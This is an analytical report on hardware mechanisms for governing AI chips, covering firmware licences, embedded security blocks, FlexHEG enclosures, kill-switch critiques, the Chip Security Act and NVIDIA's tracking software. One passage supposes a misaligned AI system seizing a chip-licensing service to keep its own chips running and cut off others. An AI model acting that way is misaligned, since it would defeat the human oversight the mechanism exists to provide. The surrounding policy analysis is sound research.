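RAND's scheme could measure more than clock cycles. According to Ansari, the RAND report notes that the H100 already counts arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power use and the data it exchanges with other chips. A manufacturer could add logic that limits each of these counts according to the licence. O'Gara and colleagues see two advantages in tracking several quantities. The measurements can be checked against one another, and regulators can adjust the limits if AI development comes to depend on different resources.

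Ansari is more doubtful about the counters. Engineers designed them to find faults, and firmware can access them, so he considers this approach the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat. He would use it for domestic regulation, where the companies that run the chips cooperate, and wait for a separate, physically protected processor before relying on licences between states.

### Commercial precedents

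Many everyday products already use signed permissions that the customer cannot simply override. CNAS points out that iPhones block unauthorised applications, Google remotely verifies the chips in its data centres, and some multiplayer games use a security chip to prevent cheating. In a later paper (December 2024), CNAS adds that Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, helps deter theft. These systems control which software runs or confirm that it is genuine, and most of them benefit honest customers.

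Intel On Demand is a closer precedent because it unlocked functions already present in a data-centre processor. Intel sold some of its Xeon server processors with specialised circuits switched off, including ones that speed up data transfers and database queries. Customers could pay once to activate them permanently or pay according to use. Intel's published documentation for the system includes separate files on attestation and on a "meter certificate", so the company had already worked on combining licences with signed evidence from the chip.

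The programme now appears to be over. Intel archived the programme's public software repository on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* adds that Intel removed most of the documents from its website. Customers had objected that they were paying twice, because the circuits were already inside processors they had bought.

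Intel On Demand is still evidence that a manufacturer can build and sell server processors with licence checks. It is weaker evidence that customers would accept such checks on AI chips, because Intel's customers lost only optional extras if they declined to pay, whereas the owner of a licensed accelerator could lose nearly all of its performance. The programme's apparent failure is also little evidence about security, because the criticism described in the coverage was a response to the pricing, and there is no mention of a successful attack on the licences.

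### Azure Sphere item by item

Azure Sphere does not appear in CNAS's published summary of its report, the summary's 12 notes, or the eight references in Petrie's 2024 paper. Both proposals still closely resemble Azure Sphere because all three draw on the same established techniques.

| | Azure Sphere | Proposed licences for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each chip generates its own key pairs, and Microsoft keeps the public keys | The H100 has keys fused in at manufacture; Petrie's licence needs only a device number that is hard to change |
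| Proof of health | Required for every certificate | Desirable in Petrie's design but not essential |
| Renewal | About every 24 hours, online | After a set amount of use; the file can travel offline |
| Updates | Microsoft sends them, and a device can delay them briefly | The owner installs them, under legal or commercial pressure |
| Protection against old software | One-time fuses | A version counter that can only go up |
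| Who enforces the permission | The services that the device contacts | The chip itself |
| After a refusal | The device loses its connections but keeps working locally | The chip halts or runs at 1% of its speed |

The first five rows describe much the same mechanisms. Petrie assumes that the manufacturer of an AI chip keeps track of each chip's public key, as Microsoft does. He wants the chip to sign a report of its minimum firmware version, so that a regulator can confirm that the owner has installed the licensing firmware and cannot return to earlier firmware.

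A licensing authority could make renewal depend on such a report, as Microsoft does. It could also require reports of a chip's activity or location, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests. It could then refuse to renew the licence of a chip that had healthy software but was in the wrong country.

The last two rows show that Azure Sphere lacks a gate on computation. Adding that gate changes which secrets matter most. Someone who copied one Azure Sphere device's private key could impersonate that device. Petrie's basic licence doesn't require the chip to hold a secret, since the chip only checks the regulator's signature with a public key. But someone who stole the regulator's private key could license every chip in the scheme.

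### Can commercial security resist the chip's owner?

The standard objection is that manufacturers did not design secure boot and attestation on data-centre GPUs to resist someone who has physical possession of the chip. These features mainly protect a cloud provider's customers from intruders and from one another. An operating licence has to resist tampering by the owner, who can open the case and take as long as necessary.

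The licensing proposals accept this point. CNAS acknowledges that commercial versions are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. RAND's report, as Ansari notes, likewise finds that the H100's protections do not cover physical attacks on the operation of the GPU itself. Petrie calls his own design "not fully secure".

Petrie replies that training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so an attack is a serious threat only if someone can repeat it cheaply and reliably. Attacks that need expensive equipment or delicate changes to each chip might produce a few unlicensed GPUs, but not a cluster. Unannounced inspections would make an attack riskier for any owner who wanted to stay on good terms with the regulator. Petrie also proposes independent testing and rewards for researchers who report flaws privately.

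This is a reasonable answer to physical attacks, although Petrie puts it cautiously and has no test results to support it. As Petrie recognises, it works less well for flaws in the firmware, since a method that defeats the check on one chip may work on every chip with the same version. The manufacturer can repair the flaw and raise the minimum version, but a chip whose owner never installs the repair stays vulnerable. In the CNAS architecture, the module would block a chip with outdated firmware, which should force the owner to update unless the flaw also lets the owner bypass the module.

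CNAS answers the objection mainly by matching the protection to the setting. It distinguishes owners who would spend little on an attack and fear being caught, those who would spend more but still want to avoid being caught, and those who don't care whether they are caught. Tamper-evidence could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. The most hostile settings need stronger hardware and much more testing, so CNAS proposes that the US government grant export permissions place by place as the devices become more secure. It also recommends a public prize for finding weaknesses in today's AI chips.

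The staged plan is persuasive for a company in a friendly country that might be tempted to resell its chips. It offers less against a smuggling network, whose chips are in places that inspectors cannot visit. The licence would have to work there without inspections, and the designer of the firmware version considers it open to physical attack.

### Where the idea stood in 2026

The most recent detailed assessment is Ansari's survey of April 2026. Ansari rates remote disablement, in which a chip slows down or stops when nobody renews its licence, as "requires R&D" on technical grounds, which he defines as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. He rates it "speculative" on political grounds, because importing countries may refuse to let a foreign power control whether their chips run.

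Hardware-enforced compute licences and off-switches built throughout a chip are also rated as needing research and development. Ansari considers remote attestation a near-term prospect if it builds on existing commercial features, but a research problem if it has to resist a state that holds the chips. The parts that accelerators would share with Azure Sphere are therefore closer to use than the gate on computation.

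Ansari based his ratings on published work and chose the more conservative rating where sources disagreed. He didn't test any hardware, and none of his 20 categories is a firmware-only licence like Petrie's, so his survey doesn't refute Petrie's estimate that a manufacturer could build one in months. But in 2024 Petrie hoped for deployment within a year in the best case, and two years later Ansari still placed hardware-enforced licensing in the category for technologies without working prototypes.

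Researchers have continued to develop the idea on paper. Kulp, the lead author of the RAND report, was also a lead author of the 2025 study by O'Gara and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop with hardware-security specialists. O'Gara and colleagues describe research on licensing for AI hardware as nascent. Their open questions include whether existing secure-boot technology can protect a licence from tampering and how much computing each licence should allow.

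The delay matters because a finished design takes years to spread. According to Ansari, the CNAS report estimated that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had the new hardware. If leading firms had begun in December 2026, that would put widespread deployment between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The plan also relies on a few companies in allied countries making nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this concentration may end before the work is finished.

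## The case for off-switches built throughout the chip

Firmware licensing would be quick to introduce because it reuses security hardware that chips already have. But the decision to run depends on one program in one place. In September 2025 Petrie, who had proposed the firmware design the year before, warned that a sophisticated physical attack could target such single points of failure. His newer design moves the licence check into the circuits that do the computing, so the chip does no useful work until it receives permission.

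Like firmware licensing, the new design is based on the premise that no "off" signal can reliably reach a shielded, disconnected chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Petrie and three co-authors, concludes that letting a licence expire is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely.

A better cloud service would not solve this problem, because withholding permission stops a chip only if a mechanism on the chip shuts it down when permission is missing. Petrie aims to make that mechanism very hard for the owner to remove.

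### Thousands of independent locks

Petrie would spread thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across each chip. Each block works independently and controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or message passing. In his smallest example, a block controls a junction that sends data left if the first digit of an address is 0 and right if it is 1. If some of these junctions stopped working, the chip would produce faulty results.

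Every block keeps its own usage allowance:

1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero and the operation that the block controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random nonce. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner passes them to whoever grants permission.
3. This authority signs a licence for each nonce, and the owner returns the licences to the chip.
4. The block checks the signature on its licence. If the licence is valid for its nonce, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
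5. The allowance falls by one with each operation that the block permits. At zero, the block stops the operation again.

On Azure Sphere, Microsoft's service sends the nonce and the device signs it to prove its health. In Petrie's design, the block sends the nonce and the authority signs it, which proves to the block that the permission is new. As with a firmware licence, the block only verifies a signature, so it needs just a public key and holds no secret that an owner could extract. Petrie leaves open how the authority should decide whom to license.

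Random nonces also remove a limit of the firmware design, which used up a fuse for every licence. A block doesn't need to store old licences, because each one fits a single nonce. An owner also can't save up licences for a chip that is switched off, because the allowance returns to zero at every start and an old licence won't match the new nonce.

Petrie argues that this arrangement reverses the usual imbalance in computer security, where a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. Someone trying to unlock one of these chips would have to get past all or most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits. His goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more.

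### The size of a lock

A block needs about 9,000 logic gates, nearly all of them for checking signatures. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100.

Ansari considers this budget tight. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that protecting such small circuits against physical attack takes extra space, power and design effort. But there is room for error, since blocks five times as large would still take up only 2.5% of the chip's transistors.

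The engineering work may be a bigger obstacle than the extra transistors. Petrie expects that thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout, and he acknowledges that a flaw in them could stop a legitimate user's chip. Designers already manage the risk of such flaws in the many ready-made circuits they buy from other companies for their chips. But the leading accelerator companies would have to do much of the engineering themselves.

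To show that a random nonce will practically never repeat, Petrie estimates how many licences an authority might issue, but his total is about ten times too high. He assumes two licences a day for each of 1,000 blocks on a million chips over five years. That comes to 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup>, not the 36 × 10<sup>12</sup> he gives, which would be about right for 10,000 blocks a chip. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because a 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values. Even with the larger count, the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

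### One guarded processor

Petrie has also worked on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, a design that concentrates the protection in one place. David "davidad" Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, originated the concept. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early version.

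A FlexHEG puts the accelerator and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. This sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can inspect, encrypt or block the data that passes between them. For example, it could count the operations used to train a model and sign a statement that the total stayed below an agreed limit, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce the limit or require a current licence.

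The guarantee processor runs open-source firmware that its controllers can update. Depending on the configuration, an update might need approval from the chip's owner alone or from several governments. The processor could also block the accelerator if the owner failed to install updates regularly, for instance every three months. This requirement would act as a second dead man's switch alongside the licence.

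Dalrymple originally wanted chips that would enforce agreed rules entirely by themselves, so that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. By April 2025 he and his co-authors thought this infeasible for early versions, partly because a chip cannot observe its user's purpose. A chip searching software for security flaws cannot detect whether the user means to repair or exploit them. Licences let an authority act on information the chip lacks, such as a report of theft.

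If someone tries to open the enclosure, its sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the chip's secret keys and, optionally, permanently damages the accelerator. The designers would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

The FlexHEG papers describe the enclosure as tamper-proof. O'Gara and colleagues reserve that word for protection that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to defeat, and use "tamper-resistant" for protection that is too expensive for some attackers to defeat, but not all. The second term fits current technology better, because Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, judge that states can probably compromise the best existing enclosures.

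Manufacturers have sold secure enclosures for decades, mainly to protect small processors that handle cryptographic keys. Accelerators are harder to enclose because they give off far more heat, up to 1,200 watts for one recent NVIDIA chip. Petrie and colleagues calculated that if a 700-watt chip shed its heat through two centimetres of solid copper, it would be 42°C hotter than the far side of the metal. They suggest alternatives such as circulating liquid inside the enclosure and passing the heat to a second liquid at the wall.

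False alarms are another difficulty. O'Gara and colleagues point out that even a low rate could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If each of a cluster's 10,000 enclosures gave one false alarm in ten years, the operator would face almost three a day. If alarms triggered a destructive response, each one would ruin at least one accelerator.

The guarantee processor must also keep up with the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting everything an H100 exchanges with neighbouring chips over its fastest links would take the equivalent of 3% of its computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic would take about 11%. Ansari regards the full overhead of routing a chip's data through a guarantee processor as an open question.

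### Spreading the protection or concentrating it

| | Embedded security blocks | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| Where the check takes place | In thousands of circuits across the chip | In one processor beside the accelerator |
| What the check can control | Whether the chip runs | Whether the chip runs and what kinds of work it does |
| Main physical protection | The number of blocks | A sealed enclosure |
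| Changes after manufacture | None to the keys or algorithms wired into a block | Firmware updates with the required signatures |
| Use with existing accelerators | No | Possibly, with added parts |
| Main weakness, according to Ansari | No single protective boundary around the blocks | A single point of failure |

The distributed design is better for a plain shutdown, because it needs only a yes or no from the authority and no single component controls whether the whole chip runs. A FlexHEG is more useful to rival states that want to know how each other's chips are being used, since the security blocks in Petrie's basic design report nothing about the work they permit. Outsiders may also find it easier to examine one small open-source processor than thousands of circuits inside a company's proprietary chip.

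The two approaches are compatible. Petrie lists secure enclosures among the additional protections for a chip with embedded blocks.

### What researchers have built so far

Ansari's view that embedded off-switches lack working prototypes covers FlexHEGs too, although researchers have built or simulated some of the parts. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that a FlexHEG demonstration unit was being built from off-the-shelf components for less than $5,000. They did not intend it to meet their full security requirements. Petrie and Aarne later mentioned an existing prototype that measures power use in detail, which is a way to monitor an accelerator but not to lock it.

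A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) covered work on making a GPU destroy itself when someone tampers with it. Forzani (2026), in the Princeton undergraduate thesis *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, verified a GPU kill switch in circuit-level design code. This switch responds to a stop signal, so it does not address Petrie's premise. None of these projects produced an accelerator that will not run without a licence.

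Petrie's design needs no new science. Other engineers have published compact circuits for checking signatures and generating random numbers, and he took his size estimates from their work. But his design exists only on paper, and nobody has shown that thousands of these circuits can work together on a fast commercial chip without slowing it down or stopping it by mistake.

Supporters blame the lack of a prototype partly on money. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay by one of the FlexHEG authors for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that chip companies are unlikely to develop the technology unaided. It proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million, a small sum by the AI industry's standards. If the programme started in December 2026, it would produce a mature prototype at the end of 2029, and industry would still have to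 turn it into a product.

### The chips that come before

New chip designs don't change accelerators already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add FlexHEG hardware to all leading designs. The older generation would remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new chips went on sale. If manufacturers began in December 2026, the process would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

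The second part of the estimate depends on how fast the world's stock of computing power grows. Petrie cites Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the industry and has found that the stock of computing power from NVIDIA chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, the chips in use today would make up about a tenth of the total after 2.7 years and about 4% after 3.9 years. If the stock grew more slowly, today's chips would remain important for longer.

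An old chip stays just as fast as its share of the total falls. Ansari notes that better algorithms continually reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability. A smuggler's cluster of unlocked chips might therefore become more dangerous each year even as it falls behind the frontier. The displacement argument works best if the danger comes only from the most advanced systems.

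Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEGs in large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. But by their figures, a manufacturer that began work in April 2025 could not have replaced older chips with new hardware until about the end of 2028. They therefore also examined parts that could be added to existing machines, such as the network interface controller, which connects accelerators to the rest of the data centre. Other companies can supply this component, so the work might not depend on the accelerator's manufacturer.

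Petrie and Aarne accept that an added part is easier to separate from the accelerator than one built into it. The options that could be ready soonest therefore lack much of the protection that made new silicon attractive, and firmware licensing may be needed in the meantime.

### Keys and algorithms that cannot change

Petrie would wire the authority's public key permanently into each block, so that nobody, including the authority, could replace it. Azure Sphere devices also have one permanent Microsoft key, but they use it mainly to check a bundle of other keys that Microsoft can renew. In Petrie's main design, every licence depends directly on the permanent key.

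A firmware update therefore could not fix the problem if the matching private key were stolen. If the authority lost every copy of the key, the chips that rely on it would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie suggests sharing control of the key among several parties, keeping backups in several places and giving different batches of chips different keys. These measures would make the theft or loss of a key less likely and limit the number of chips affected, but they could not repair those chips.

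The algorithm is just as permanent. Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, which are common and well tested, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer might be able to forge them. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that owners have to replace hardware when an algorithm built into it becomes obsolete.

Newer, quantum-resistant algorithms are also risky, because cryptographers have had less time to look for flaws in them. *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (Ward Beullens, 2022) describes a practical attack on Rainbow, a signature scheme that had reached the final round of the US competition to choose quantum-resistant standards.

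Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use quantum-resistant signatures, others would share a secret key with the authority, and a few would compare stored secrets without cryptography. If one algorithm failed, the blocks that used the others would still not work without a licence. This is a strong defence against forged licences. But some blocks would again hold secrets, and the authority would have to keep a matching copy of each secret. More kinds of block also mean more designs in which a fault could stop a legitimate user's chip.

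A FlexHEG has less of this problem because its controllers can send the guarantee processor new algorithms in a firmware update. The exception is the minimum rules that would let some versions do basic, safe work without a licence. Petrie and his co-authors concede that making owners update those rules would be difficult, so any mistakes in them could last as long as the chip.

Replacing chips regularly helps both designs. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that accelerators may last only about three years, which would give designers frequent chances to correct mistakes. Petrie plans for five years. But both timetables depend on owners being able to buy new chips when they want them, and smugglers have good reason to keep old ones running.

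## The case against a remote disable function

Some critics object to off-switches in principle, and better engineering would not satisfy them. NVIDIA and a number of security specialists argue that nobody should be able to disable a customer's accelerator remotely. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade body, opposes even mandatory tracking.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, want chips to have location verification and would rely on law enforcement to deal with smugglers. They disagree sharply with the industry about tracking, but neither side's policy would stop a smuggled chip from working.

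### NVIDIA's objection

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A back door is a hidden way around a system's protections. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that someone could use the chips to track their users or disable them remotely. CSIS notes that the Trump administration had reversed a restriction on H20 sales to China only weeks earlier.

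NVIDIA denied the allegation. In August it argued in a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." that GPUs should never have such features. It described a kill switch as a single point of failure, a permanent weakness outside the owner's control that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit. It compared the idea to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

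Phone makers already let people find or wipe a lost phone remotely. NVIDIA responded to this comparison by saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, later quoted that line in support of location checks.

Azure Sphere partly meets this standard of user control. Customers can ask Microsoft to block devices they have lost, but Microsoft alone decides which software to distrust. An operating licence cannot meet the standard, because its purpose is to stop an owner who wants to keep using the hardware.

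A thief with NVIDIA's signing key could presumably already produce firmware that damages the company's chips. But the owner still decides whether and when to install firmware, and a compulsory licence would remove much of that choice.

### A new point of attack

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group that works on security law, made a more detailed case against the Chip Security Act in 2025. It pointed out that American government departments, armed forces and infrastructure companies use the same chip models that the United States exports. A foreign attacker who found a flaw in a compulsory security mechanism could therefore exploit that flaw against them. If the mechanism could disable chips, an attack on a hospital or a power network might kill people if the surrounding systems had no fallback. Older chips might keep the flaw long after manufacturers had fixed it in newer ones.

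This argument is strongest against a chip that obeys an "off" command, since anyone who could forge the command could stop every chip that received it. The licensing proposals mostly avoid such commands. In Petrie's firmware design, a thief who copied the regulator's key could license smuggled chips but could not use it to stop other people's chips. An attacker who wanted to stop chips would have to keep the regulator from issuing licences until owners had used up the ones they held. A forged message therefore could not shut chips down instantly, but an attacker could still attempt extortion by blocking new licences.

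Both CSIS and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way for the government to read them. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, revealed a serious flaw in the chip. The Center describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the back door, but Blaze had shown that users could keep the encryption and block the government's access. Clipper is therefore a better precedent for an owner evading a control than for an outsider hijacking one.

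Clipper's commercial history gives the critics firmer support. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, according to the Center, and CSIS says European and Asian firms sold alternatives by appealing to privacy and sovereignty.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location checks are nothing like Clipper, because they need no new hardware and cannot read a customer's data. This is a fair defence of location checks but a weaker one of operating licences, because even a licence delivered entirely in firmware would interfere with the chip's work.

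### Misuse by those in control

A disable function could also cause harm while working as designed. In 2024, Sastry, Heim and colleagues sketched a chip that slows down when a regulator stops renewing its permission. They warned that criminals, governments or a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) could abuse such a mechanism.

A government could refuse licences to a political opponent's company or to a country with which it had a trade dispute. Every signature would be genuine, so the chips could not detect the abuse. An AI system that gained control of the licensing service could renew permission for the chips it was running on and withhold it from all others, in which case an off-switch intended as a defence against dangerous AI would protect the system it was meant to stop.

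Importing countries have a related objection. If their banks, hospitals and ministries ran on licensed chips, they would all depend on a foreign regulator's continued goodwill. Ansari gave remote disablement his lowest political rating for this reason.

CSIS expects some governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and Europe to look for suppliers that impose fewer political conditions. It cites the American F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly over concerns about US control through embedded software. But CSIS also lists rising costs and a desire for strategic autonomy among their reasons, so it is unclear from this example how much the software mattered.

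China's government objects to much milder measures as well. When members of Congress moved to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill in July 2026, Beijing called the proposed curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It has its own reasons to object, since effective controls would deny Chinese companies access to chips they want. According to CSIS, Beijing has used earlier export controls to justify large investments in Chinese chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads.

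The prediction that customers will leave is plausible but largely untested. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, published in 2025, judged that Chinese competitors such as Huawei were far behind American firms in quality and scale. Customers who dislike a control may accept it as long as every alternative is worse, while paying to develop a better one.

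### The ASML precedent

Some strategic equipment reportedly has a remote disable function already. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses them to produce most of the world's leading chips. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could shut the machines down remotely. Both companies declined to comment.

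If the report is right, a very demanding customer has kept buying equipment that its supplier can disable. That weakens the claim that no serious buyer would accept such a function. It also suggests that a supplier can hold that power for years without any publicly known misuse.

The circumstances were unusually favourable, though. In the case Bloomberg described, TSMC, ASML and their governments would all want to keep the machines out of an invader's hands, so TSMC could regard the function as protection for its own property, whereas the operator of a smuggled accelerator would regard it as an attack. ASML has sold only hundreds of these machines, each costing more than €200 million, and knows where they are. Because the companies have not explained how the function works, the precedent is no evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker with time to study the machine.

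ASML's machines also depend on their maker for regular servicing. The MATCH Act, one of the three bills Congress was considering for the defence bill, would require companies such as ASML to get US permission before servicing restricted machines in China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Refusing to service a machine resembles refusing to renew a licence, except that the machine fails gradually and needs no special circuit to disable it. Accelerators give lawmakers less of this leverage because they need much less from their manufacturer after installation.

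### Chips that prove where they are

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga led a matching bill in the House. It would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use some method of detecting diversion, and to tell the US Commerce Department when they had credible evidence of it. A July 2025 draft, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several acceptable methods:

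- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- certification by a US-headquartered company that it still controls the chips
- a location check based on the time a chip takes to answer a trusted server
- any other method that the Secretary of Commerce finds can verify location with significant confidence.

The timed check uses a server at a known place, called a landmark. The landmark sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a signed proof of its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, the round-trip time *t* sets an upper limit on the distance *d* between them:

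*d* ≤ *ct* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives the answer after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. Signals in real cables travel more slowly and rarely in a straight line, so the chip is probably much closer than the limit.

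Critics quoted by CSIS say that owners could defeat location checks by adding artificial delays or routing traffic through other countries. These tactics do work against methods that infer location from a network address. In a timed check, however, any extra delay makes the chip appear further away. An owner can use delay to stop a chip from proving that it is in Malaysia, but delay alone cannot make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be there. Faking the location would require copying the chip's private key or breaking its security in some other way.

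Timed checks would also be cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US research group, estimated that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million, according to Transformer. Running 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For comparison, CSIS puts the cost of designing one leading AI chip at more than $500 million. Researchers have demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100 using ordinary rented cloud servers, so a dedicated network of landmarks might be unnecessary.

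The industry questions whether a demonstration is enough to establish technical feasibility. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade bodies asked Congress for a full feasibility review before it legislated. In March 2026 the Association described the tracking mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund objects that companies cannot reasonably oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as a reason to wait.

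Interpreting the results is harder. CSIS notes that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that does not respond may just be switched off. Some data centres have no outside connection, which is why the bill also accepts audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so an operator might have time to move incriminating equipment.

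A chip may also be misused in a country where it is allowed. A server in Singapore could belong to an American cloud company or to a front for a Chinese one, and a customer in China can rent an approved chip over the internet. The Commerce Department addressed remote access separately in a rule it announced on 16 November 2026.

There is a good case for tracking the location of AI chips without adding a remote disable function. Smugglers usually work through a distributor or shell company in a third country that buys the chips legally, re-exports them and then disappears. An early warning from location tracking would let the manufacturer refuse the company's next order and let investigators begin while the company still had an office and a bank account. Supporters also argue that reliable tracking would allow the United States to sell more chips to countries it now treats with suspicion.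 Tracking alone would also avoid the need to guard a key that could shut down other people's computers.

Leaving out a disable function is a drawback when the warning comes too late. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that a chip with such location software would keep processing AI workloads even after someone had moved it. If the chip is in a country that will not cooperate, American investigators can punish the people who sent it there, but probably cannot get it back.

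### Whether the Act could lead to a disable function

The Act also calls for a follow-up study of further security mechanisms, and the two sides disagree about where the study might lead. The Senate version instructed the Departments of Commerce and Defense to examine "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy saw this as a route to a mandatory kill switch, and cited the RAND and CNAS reports as evidence that influential people wanted one.

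The House draft of July 2025 appears to delete that item. It also adds a clause that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device work only inside a permitted area.)

The Act's clause on kill switches prevents anyone from reading the Act as an order to require one, but it does not clearly prevent a Secretary from choosing to do so. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund therefore overstates the clause when it concludes that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The same draft keeps a general instruction to study any other method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use of the chips. A future Secretary who wanted a disable function would have some basis for claiming the power, though opponents would have a strong argument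 that Congress never intended it.

The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gave the Secretary more discretion. According to Rehman, the original bill said that the Secretary "shall" require any enhanced mechanisms judged appropriate, whereas the committee text says "may". The committee also extended the deadline for basic mechanisms from 180 days to one year, and the deadline for the follow-up study from one year to two. The Secretary would then have two more years to impose any further requirement. If the Act became law in that form in December 2026, such a requirement might not come until the end of 2030.

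Critics can also point to the plans of one of the bill's supporters, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips. In May 2025 Reuters reported that he wanted regulators to write rules on tracking chips and on preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. He later cosponsored the Chip Security Act. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review.

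Foster's plans support the prediction that some lawmakers will ask for a remote disable function once tracking is in place, but they do not show that the present Act allows one. If the Act did, he would have less need for another bill.

### What NVIDIA's own tracking software can do

Foster also said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, during technical discussions, that they could implement the tracking measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. Foster has a stake in the matter, but his account fits the demonstration on the H100 and NVIDIA's subsequent actions better than the Association's doubts do.

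In December 2025 NVIDIA announced software that lets customers monitor their GPUs across many sites. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, that sends data on each machine to an NVIDIA cloud service. The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, reports which GPUs the customer has, along with their power use, temperature and health, and can show where they are. It also uses remote attestation to check that GPUs run approved, unaltered firmware, as NVIDIA explains in its technical introduction.

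Fleet Intelligence can't disable a chip. NVIDIA states that the software "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations" and collects read-only data. TechSpot reports that NVIDIA could see a GPU in a prohibited region but would have no technical way to deactivate it through the service. Converge Digest confirms that the agent in the released version is still read-only.

Of the products described so far, this is the closest equivalent for accelerators to Azure Sphere's daily check, because a manufacturer's cloud service examines signed evidence from chips in the field. But the customer installs the agent and could presumably remove it, whereas attestation is part of Azure Sphere's operating system. The service can also monitor Hopper chips such as the H100, but its attestation works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to Converge Digest.

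The software was optional for customers at first. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run it. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the software will verify the identity and location of their NVIDIA products for audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls.

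Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports that NVIDIA will also carry out physical checks on site. The headline calls the tool "hardware-level" tracking, but NVIDIA describes it as a software agent.

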